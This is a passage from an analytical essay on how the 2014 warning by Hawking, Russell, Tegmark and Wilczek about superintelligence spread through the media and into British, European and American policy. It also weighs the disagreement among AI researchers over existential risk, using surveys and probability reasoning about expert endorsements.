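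Tegmark had raised the question of AI's goals in 2013. He compared future AI to a child who outdoes its parents, and pointed out that parents feel proud of such a child unless it turns out to be a highly intelligent mass murderer. It would make "a huge difference", he wrote, whether advanced life kept "our most cherished goals". He gave no reason to expect that it would lose them, but he made clear that the question mattered. The newspaper article left this out, perhaps for lack of space. Russell later supplied the missing premise with his argument about wrong objectives.

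How much the gap matters depends on which conclusion a reader draws, but the case for research holds despite it. If a machine might become more powerful than humanity and nobody knows what it would do, that is a good reason to find out. Tegmark had argued in his essay that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity "in our lifetime", people should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do, which would have meant roughly $750 billion a year worldwide. The two percentages need not match, since a sensible budget depends on how much danger each extra dollar removes as well as on how likely the danger is. The four authors left these figures out, and their vaguer request is easier to defend.

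The authors wrote that success might be the last event in human history *unless* people learn to avoid the risks. This presents disaster as a serious prospect if nobody acts, but the text doesn't explain why it would be.

The article opened with a Hollywood thriller, and some readers interpreted its warning in terms of films. In *Why "Intelligent" Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old*, the wellness author Deepak Chopra took the article to be about "machines that turn on their masters to destroy humankind", a phrase none of its four authors had used. A blogger reposted the closing paragraphs as *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

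The biographies below the American version of Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) list a Fundamental Physics Prize winner, a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the physicist who wrote *Our Mathematical Universe* and a Nobel laureate. A reader who finished the article still wondering why a very clever machine should be an enemy would find only one reason there to worry, which was that these four people were worried. Three of the biographies describe work in physics, which supports the step about particles but does much less for the steps after it. Whether such credentials ought to persuade anyone is a harder question, but the article depended on them where its argument was incomplete.

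### The first readers

Yudkowsky's readers noticed this too, although they agreed with the article. One thought it had too little argument to persuade anybody who was not already concerned. Another called it an argument from authority, and asked what more six paragraphs could do for Huffington Post readers who were new to the subject. A third gave the physicists little weight because they were writing so far outside their field, but was startled to see Russell's name. This reader had met him as a student and remembered a thoughtful man who was not given to pet theories. These are only a few comments from an unusual audience, but those readers knew the full argument and could see how much of it was missing.

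They were still pleased. One called the article the biggest endorsement the cause had received so far, but found nothing new in it and wished it had appeared somewhere more respectable. Another was surprised that Russell had not mentioned MIRI in an interview, since his own textbook cites Yudkowsky. Someone replied that MIRI had no standing in academia and would not gain any soon.

Outside that circle, people tended to treat the article as news about Hawking or the film. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* named the other three authors in the text but joked that the film had certainly got Hawking thinking. On 9 May the American radio programme behind *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) billed Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch as "scientist-film critics". They explained what it would take to upload a mind and what worried them about strong AI,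 meaning machines with general intelligence like a person's. MIT News credited Tegmark and summarised the article as a call to spend more money on studying the "robotic revolution", although the London text contains neither "robot" nor "money". In the *Atlantic* that May, James Hamblin observed that eminent scientists were warning of threats to human life and that most people did not care.

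## How the warning spread through press and government

In October 2016, a committee of the British Parliament quoted the four scientists' article, two and a half years after newspapers printed it. In 1988, the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues had proposed a theory, the social amplification of risk, that describes how a warning might spread from newspapers to Parliament. They wanted to explain why the public sometimes fears a danger much more, or much less, than its likely damage would suggest.

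In this theory, the process begins with a signal, usually an accident. People hear about it from a source they trust, the press repeats it, and the public responds with worry, jokes or changes in what it buys. Institutions then respond with inquiries, rules or money, and the press reports on those too, so the process can reinforce itself. In 1979 a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania killed nobody, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power and made new plants harder to build. The same steps can also make a danger seem smaller, for example when an official inquiry concludes there is little to worry about.

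AI fits this sequence except at the start, because there had been no accident with a superintelligence. The signal was instead a statement by famous people, who were also the trusted source, so much depended on who was speaking.

### From the spring article to Bill Gates

The article's warning appeared in April and May 2014, but reporters mostly treated it as news about Hawking or a film. The next prominent warnings came from Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In an interview that year, quoted in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), Musk said he had invested in AI companies to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make money. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he told an audience at MIT that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

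In his August post, Musk recommended Bostrom's newly published *Superintelligence* and did not mention the scientists. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written a chapter together on the ethics of AI. Musk's alarm therefore seems to have come through people much closer to the singularitarians than to Hawking and the other physicists.

Hawking spoke again on 2 December. Intel had built him a new communication system, with software from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, when its reporter asked about this modest piece of AI, Hawking answered that primitive AI had already proved very useful but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, held back by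 slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He had described this race between computers and genes in 2001, but the spring article had left it out.

The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who disagreed. He expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a "decently long time" and thought AI would probably do good. But he acknowledged that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. The BBC then cited Musk as someone who shared Hawking's concern.

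This time the press repeated the warning quickly. On the same day, the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express reprinted the BBC's text and headline as *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014). Two days later, Dowe wrote in *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (2014) that Hawking had "revived the debate" about machines taking over. The word "revived" is slight evidence that the spring article had not kept the subject in the news. That month, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the "buzzing" in the media to comments by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's book.

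An open letter on AI research priorities, signed by Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers, appeared in January 2015. Late that month Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said while answering questions from the public on Reddit that superintelligence concerned him, that he agreed with Musk, and that he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

Journalists and politicians kept citing Hawking, Musk and Gates together for years. Only Hawking was a scientist, and none of the three worked on AI. If the warning spread because of their fame, much of that fame came from business, which makes it harder to credit the spread to scientific prestige.

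### What people posted and what newspapers printed

Films had been preparing the public for this message for decades. Neri's *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence* examines how comics, television and cinema combined with public lectures by prominent people to form society's fears of AI. Before writing the book, Neri worked with a colleague on the most direct measurement of the change in public perception. They applied the theory of social amplification to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when users began to connect AI with danger, and what kind of danger they had in mind.

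The two researchers found that Twitter users mostly portrayed AI risk as existential risk, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed it to experts' public statements and said that actual disasters had not, so far, driven the perception of risk. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a crash that briefly erased almost a trillion dollars from the value of American shares, and in August 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Neither event gave AI its reputation for danger, perhaps because few people thought of trading programs as AI, or because financial losses frighten people less than the prospect of extinction.

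The Twitter posts are better evidence of when the topic grew than of why. The researchers acknowledged that tracing how it spread would require another study, using network analysis. Without one, we can't tell whether people were sharing Hawking's interview, Musk's remarks, a review of Bostrom's book or a joke about the *Terminator* films. Twitter's users were also not a representative sample of the public.

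Existential risk became the leading image of AI's dangers, but that does not mean people mainly thought of AI as dangerous. In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) studied about 200,000 posts from February 2017, more than two years after Hawking's interview, by some 33,000 people who had used hashtags such as #ai and #machinelearning. A program that scores the emotional content of words found 65% more positive emotion than negative, even though Twitter is known for gloom. Many of these users described themselves as entrepreneurs, managers or consultants, so they had more reason than most people to be cheerful about AI.

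The same researchers compared these users with thirty "AI influencers" from an IBM list that included Musk. The influencers' posts were also mostly positive, though 38% more negative than those of the ordinary users. Most of the influencers' posts got few or no retweets, but a few were shared very widely. Their median post got none, against two for the ordinary users, but their average was about 40, against 19, and their most popular post got 31,297, against 3,364. The comparison is rough, since the researchers collected the influencers' whole timelines and the most popular posts may not have been about AI.

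The best long-term data on newspaper coverage comes from Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who studied the *New York Times* from January 1986 to May 2016. According to a summary by Manikonda and colleagues, discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic, while fear of losing control of AI grew in the later years. Attention to AI was therefore already rising five years before the scientists' article appeared. Fast and Horvitz measured the topics and mood of articles but not whom they quoted, so their data can't show whether the scientists replaced the singularitarians in the newspaper's coverage.

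### Governments respond

The closest study of how the warning passed from the press into government is a 2019 paper by Galanos, who calls Hawking, Musk and other prestigious commentators "expanding experts". Galanos compiled a chronology of their press statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced them into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos also complained that AI specialists were largely missing from these debates. The "expanding experts" include both scientists and entrepreneurs, so even if Galanos is right about their influence, the study does not show how much of it came from the scientists.

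Three of the documents appeared in October 2016: a report by a House of Commons committee, a study for the European Parliament, and a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council. The American report mainly recommended that researchers and private industry work together, the European study supported early regulation with new advisory bodies, and the British report recommended coordinating regulation with industrial development. The policy researcher Corinne Cath and colleagues thought the three had probably been written independently, and attributed the coincidence to the resurgence of AI itself. Galanos suspected that there was also a hidden common cause, and noted that proposals for regulating AI and robots that year often cited Hawking.

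Of the three, the British report has the clearest link to the spring article. The sixth paragraph of *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, discusses whether and when machines might match general human intelligence. It then quotes the article's warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". Much like the *Independent*'s headline, the committee gives Hawking prominence, crediting the line to "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" and naming the others only in a footnote.

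After the sixth paragraph, the only one that mentions fears of extinction, the committee hardly returns to the subject. The report's chapter on ethics and law covers how to check that a system works as intended, how to explain its decisions, and how to deal with bias, privacy, liability and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is about jobs, skills and research funding.

The institutes that the scientists had recommended had more influence. The committee's main proposal on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to set out principles and advise the government. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project had jointly asked for something similar, modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had also proposed a commission, so the institutes were not solely responsible for the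 recommendation.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records a hearing on 24 May at which MPs heard from FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt as well as AI and robotics researchers. The committee's report quotes Cotton-Barratt mostly on practical matters such as medical records and the difficulty of explaining a program's decisions.

Of the four institutes named in the spring article, only Yudkowsky's MIRI did not sign that joint submission. Distance doesn't explain its absence, because FLI was American too. This is a small piece of evidence for the displacement claim, because parliament heard the warning from newer, more respectable bodies without the oldest one.

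The other two governments also acknowledged the idea but did not dwell on it. The White House report described the intelligence explosion, agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. In Europe, a draft resolution of May 2016 had warned that AI might surpass people within a few decades and threaten the survival of the species. The version the European Parliament passed in February 2017 still said that AI might surpass people in the long term, but dropped the warning about survival. In the theory's terms, the institutions were now shrinking a risk that the press had amplified.

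In 2018 a House of Lords committee published a long report on AI. SCL's *AI*, an article about the report for technology lawyers, opens with a remark by Musk about nuclear weapons and two of Hawking's warnings, one slightly misquoted. PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords, also begins with Musk. The committee concentrated on more ordinary risks. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* objected to this focus, ironically naming Hawking, Musk and Gates as the sort of fantasists who fear superintelligent machines.

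Some routes into government were less public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Exchange* (2015), CSER helped organise an event with the London think tank of that name in September 2015. The account opens with an Oxford researcher's suggestion that automation could make a third of British jobs obsolete, which was an easier way to interest policymakers than talk of extinction. Martin Rees, who sits in the House of Lords, could raise the subject in Parliament himself. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists him with Bostrom and others at a parliamentary group's meeting on how to make AI safe.

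The warning also had effects outside government. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research in January 2015, and at the end of that year he helped found OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI safely and openly. The theory allows for such side effects, but this one is odd because fear of a technology helped fund more of it. Galanos cites a marketing finding that bad publicity can raise sales of a little-known product by making people aware of it, and thinks something similar may have happened with AI.

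Governments produced far more documents about AI after 2017. Canada published the first national strategy that year, and Galanos reports that thirty countries had followed by December 2020. These strategies are weak evidence of Hawking's influence, because a government that expects AI to make its country rich already has reason enough to write one.

### What the timing can and cannot show

The dates suggest that the four scientists' article did not set off the wider worry about AI on its own. It appeared in London at least five months before the quarter after which existential risk became popular on Twitter, and a newspaper article rarely has its main effect that late. Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings came in between, followed by Hawking's interview. AI was also improving throughout the period. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, which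 gave readers a reason to take ambitious predictions more seriously.

The article Hawking signed in the spring could have had an indirect effect, by showing editors that his views on AI make headlines and by making the subject seem respectable enough for others to join in. But he could easily have given the BBC the same answer in December without having signed it, since the BBC's question was about his communication system and he had held much the same view since 2001.

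Timing can rule out some causes of the rise on Twitter. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, too late to have started the rise, though the win may have helped sustain it. Timing is much less useful for separating causes that arrived together, such as Musk's remarks in October and Hawking's in December, which fall in the same quarter.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee says it opened its inquiry into AI because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the committee asked for one. The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016) dates the opening to 22 March 2016, one week after AlphaGo finished its match, and the committee's report mentions the match on its first page. Despite the timing, the committee does not give AlphaGo or the warnings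 of 2014 as the reason for the inquiry, though both may have added some urgency.

Hawking was already one of the most famous scientists in the world when he told *Focus* in 2001 that computers might take over. Newspapers reported it, but no parliamentary inquiry followed. He made nearly the same argument in 2014 to much greater effect, so his prestige cannot have been enough by itself. The obvious difference is that AI had progressed, but by then Musk and Bostrom were also making the case, and social media could spread it.

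Progress in AI alone doesn't seem to explain why the warning spread. Yudkowsky and his colleagues could point to the same advances from 2012 onwards, yet newspapers continued to give them little attention. Most plausibly, visible progress made people willing to listen, and famous speakers gave reporters someone to quote. If so, the scientists helped spread the warning, though the spring article itself seems to have been a minor cause. It is unclear whether the speakers needed to be scientists. In 2018 Henry Kissinger, a former American secretary of state with no scientific standing, published an essay warning that human society was unprepared for AI. According to Galanos, people shared it in several languages, and Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, recommended it.

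### Whether the name changes minds

Politicians act as if a well-known name helps. Hawking was quoted again at a Joint Committee on Human Rights session on AI some years after his death in 2018. By then, other speakers could cite a better authority in Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes him as an influential new commentator on the danger. Organised groups of researchers also issued warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed one group's statement on the "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament.

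Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records a 2024 Lords debate in which a peer raised the possibility that AI systems might eliminate or enslave humanity. The peer expected other members to think the idea "off with the fairies", and defended it by citing first a paragraph in a committee's report and then a conversation with Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize. Huw Price had wanted to use Cambridge's name for the same purpose, to protect the idea from ridicule.

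Citing a famous name does not show that listeners care. Experiments can test directly whether they do, and a large recent study comes close. In April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published a study of whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already does. They varied how they presented the risks of AI in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich programme for research on digitalisation. People who read dramatic warnings stayed just as alert to present problems such as discrimination and lost jobs, and worried about these more than about a distant catastrophe.

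This is useful evidence against the idea that the warnings of 2014 must have crowded out other concerns, though people who had heard such warnings for a decade may react differently from those hearing them for the first time. It is weaker evidence about whether Hawking's prestige mattered, because Hoes and Gilardi varied the account of the danger, not the person giving it. An experiment could test this by showing randomly chosen readers the same 500 words under Hawking's name, Russell's, Musk's, Yudkowsky's or no name, then asking how worried they were and whether they wanted the government to act.

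## Whether a warning from outside AI should carry weight

In May 2015 the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam asked what AI researchers thought of the dangers that Musk, Hawking and Gates had been describing. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher or, as far as he knew, had worked substantially with AI. He greatly respected all of them, and had regularly briefed Gates while working at Microsoft, but he thought people in the field were better placed to judge.

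### The objection

Naam began with Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Etzioni thought the popular fear was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be extremely good at a task without choosing its own tasks. Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep-learning team, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, argued that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, saw no need to worry about malevolent AI for the next few hundred years. He later remarked that Hawking and Rees both worked outside AI, and that people in the field knew how hard it was to get anything to work.

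This objection is serious because Hawking's reputation was excellent evidence that he understood black holes but almost no evidence about whether a program might redesign itself. The people whose work did bear on that question seemed mostly unimpressed by the warnings. A reader who cannot judge the argument, and so follows the most famous person, may do worse than one who ignores the subject. Galanos's complaint that AI specialists were missing from the policy debate applies the same point to governments.

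The objection never applied to Russell, whom Naam did not include in his trio. Etzioni's argument has also become weaker, because companies found that customers would pay for autonomy. In comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song describes AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex answered the claim about AI researchers in the same month as Naam's article, with a list of prestigious researchers who had spoken strongly about superintelligence. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reprinted his criteria. He accepted only full professors at good universities with highly cited papers, or respected scientists at big companies, and each needed several strong statements on record. Besides Russell, he included Shane Legg, a co-founder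 of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on machines that learn by trial and error.

The list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, but it can't show that many were, because Alexander went looking for worried researchers. He also included people who merely expected a singularity soon, some of whom were not afraid of it. Sutton has since argued that people should prepare to hand over to AI gracefully.

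Alexander also found that the two camps agreed more than their rhetoric implied. The sceptics kept repeating that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demands for a ban on AI research were idiotic, and he thought the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed on both points. He joked that each side wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem and nobody to panic. Russell ended a chapter of *Human Compatible* with the joke. Ten years after Alexander made it, Russell's side was asking for a ban, so the joke no longer described their position.

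### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey. He asked distinguished researchers honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought the field would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

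Russell was one of the 80 respondents to Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni counted his answer, "more than 25 years," as evidence that experts were not worried. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and had treated a distant date as a denial of danger. The same reasoning, they argued, would justify ignoring climate change. They added that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Etzioni's main target, explicitly does not claim that a breakthrough is near.

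The World Economic Forum's article of December 2014 had already made a similar point. Its two authors expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted research to begin early because they thought the work would take several decades.

Dafoe and Russell were less careful with their own data. They relied on Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe, but only 29 replied, so "more than half" could mean fifteen people. Combining the two outcomes also makes the result look more alarming, since mass unemployment could be bad on balance without threatening anyone's survival. In 2016, neither side had good evidence of what most AI researchers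 thought about extinction.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, called his own data unique, and said that time would tell. He did not defend the crucial inference that superintelligence poses no danger if it is far off.

Dafoe and Russell also used a story about expertise. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was speaking about his own field, so the story shows that even an expert can be wrong about what is impossible. But Dafoe and Russell chose a famous failure, and other expert dismissals have held up, such as physicists' rejection of perpetual motion.

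### How much a signature is worth

There is a standard way to work out how far someone's word should move a reader. It starts with the odds the reader gave the claim beforehand and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the endorsement would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. A scientist then endorses the claim, and the reader judges that such a scientist would be three times as likely to endorse it if it were true as if it were false. The odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. These numbers are invented, and the size of the change depends on how much more likely the particular scientist would be to endorse the claim if it were true.

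If four such scientists reach the same view separately, the reader multiplies the odds by three four times, which makes them 81 to 9, a probability of 90%. But if all four took their view from one friend, and would have signed whatever the friend believed, only the first signature is evidence. Once the first has signed, the other three are sure to follow whether the claim is true or false, so their signatures have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should stay at 25%.

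The signatories of 2014 fall between these cases. Three of them advised CSER and the fourth was Tegmark's colleague, but Hawking and Russell had each raised the subject years before CSER existed. A reader might reasonably give Russell the full factor of three, Hawking 1.5 because his field was not AI, and the other two nothing extra. The combined factor of 4.5 brings the odds to 1 to 2, which raises the probability from 10% to 33%. Giving all four the full factor of three would raise it to 90%.

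A warning from four scientists who came forward is also much weaker evidence than the same warning from four chosen at random. There are thousands of eminent scientists, so an organiser who needs four signatures could probably find them for quite a few false claims.

The sceptics' denials should be discounted in the same way. If a denial is three times as likely when the danger is unreal as when it is real, it exactly cancels one endorsement that is three times as likely when the danger is real. But Ng, Brooks and Etzioni were all drawing on the same experience, that the AI systems of their day were brittle and hard to build, so their denials were not three independent pieces of evidence either.

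### Unqualified or mistaken

The arithmetic also separates two complaints that critics tended to confuse, that Hawking was no expert and that his warning was wrong. Someone who says he was no expert is saying that his likelihood ratio was close to 1, in which case a reader who began at 10% should stay at about 10%. His lack of expertise is no evidence that AI is safe. To push the figure *below* 10%, a critic needs either contrary testimony from experts or an argument that the warning is mistaken.

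In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard responded to a speech Musk gave to American state governors in 2017, opening with the words "Elon Musk is wrong." He hardly mentioned Musk's qualifications, which was wise, because Howard isn't an AI researcher himself and mistakenly credits Microsoft with DeepMind's success at Go. Neither his background nor that mistake affects whether his reasons are good.

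He began with the poor record of technological forecasting. An official American report of 1937 failed to foresee nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and jet aircraft, although the science behind nearly all of them already existed. This record fairly counts against Kurzweil's confident projections, but it is an odd reason for calm, since the 1937 forecasters expected too little progress.

His second reason was that companies were building AI for particular jobs, such as driving, translation and medical diagnosis, because the market wanted it. He saw no reason for this to change. That prediction has failed, since the leading companies now compete to sell general-purpose systems.

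Howard's best point is that if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every benefit, and the same reasoning would forbid almost every invention. He is right, and the objection applies to anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but it has little force against someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

Several of the objections Russell collected in *Human Compatible* came from well-known AI researchers, so he couldn't dismiss them as the opinions of outsiders. According to Slate Star Codex, he put the worst of them in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk.

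He answered Ng's line about Mars by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because when to begin depends on how long the solution takes as well as when the danger arrives. The example shows that a distant danger can't always wait. But the comparison favors his side, because astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligence.

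In 2016 a panel of AI researchers wrote, in a report for Stanford's long-running AI100 project, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found this astonishing amid such rapid progress. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He noted that the report gave no evidence, and he suspected the panel of tribalism, a wish to defend AI against attack. He may have been right, but he was explaining the panel's belief by its members' psychology, as critics had long done with the singularitarians.

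Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably beat people at some short-term memory tasks. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but that does not protect chimpanzees, which survive because humans allow them to.

These are good replies, partly because Russell was defending a modest position. Alexander, reviewing the book, observed that Russell needed none of Bostrom's more dramatic assumptions, such as a very fast takeoff. Russell needed to claim only that machines will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this might be worth worrying about. Many sceptics could accept both claims and still think the chance of extinction is tiny.

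### Hinton and Bengio

Events in 2023 tested the expertise objection. If people had rejected the warning mainly because it came from physicists and businessmen, the same warning from the inventors of modern AI should have ended the argument.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio also changed his mind. In January 2015 he told *Popular Science* that fear of AI was out of all proportion to reality. By 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at twenty percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

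A likelihood ratio of three looks too low for testimony like this. Both men understood the technology as well as anyone, and both were revising opinions they had held in public. Neither had obviously borrowed the conclusion from a friend. Hinton, for instance, was struck that copies of a digital mind can share whatever any one of them learns, which brains can't do.

On 30 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the first two signatories of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had at least sketched an argument in their 2014 warning. The 2023 statement gave none, so any weight it carried came entirely from the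 people who signed it.

LeCun did not sign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as under 0.01%, compared with 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio. LeCun and Bengio, who shared a prize for the same body of work, therefore differ by a factor of about two thousand. The figures are rough, since some people mean extinction and others a permanent loss of control, but differing definitions are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The list also puts Yudkowsky above 95%, so Hinton and Bengio lent their authority to his warning without sharing his near-certainty. On these figures, both think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe.

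Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. They fell broadly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Their unfamiliarity may be a result of their lack of worry as well as a cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Still, someone can evidently be an expert at building AI without having studied the argument that it is dangerous, although Brooks, in objecting to Hawking and Rees, assumed that these were the same expertise.

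In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a stronger statement, organised by FLI, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Under the first condition, the ban would continue for as long as experts such as LeCun and Hinton disagreed about whether superintelligence could be developed safely. The signatories again included famous people from outside the field, such as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

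### What AI researchers think

After 2023, critics could no longer say that the warning came only from people outside AI. They said instead that Hinton and Bengio were not typical of AI researchers, a claim that can be checked with surveys.

AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known series of surveys. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Different people received different versions of the extinction question. In the plainest version, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half gave that figure or higher, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2%.

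Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. Grace defends the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She blames misunderstandings for its poor reputation with some readers and concedes that an early write-up was too brief.

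Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same question to people who had come to hear about AI risk. Before the event began, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the figure from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. About one in seven of the researchers AI Impacts approached took part, and they may well have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

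In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses the 4,260 completed surveys. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. They avoided probabilities because they doubted that experts have special knowledge of the future.

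Only about 3% of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. About 87% of the researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that a few powerful voices, including prominent scientists, had distorted the debate.

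The two surveys conflict less than their headlines do. A researcher can think that extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. The question allowed respondents only one main worry, and no topic reached 11%. The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4% worried about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and 1% about people losing their power to decide. The three groups together come to as much as 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% does not tell the full story.

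Researchers who are calmer about AI risk don't necessarily doubt that AI will become powerful. Tech Brew (2025) reported from the same survey that those who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefit than risk. Part of the disagreement is about speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated that rapid progress would make a deadly global catastrophe from AI about five times likelier than slow progress would. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

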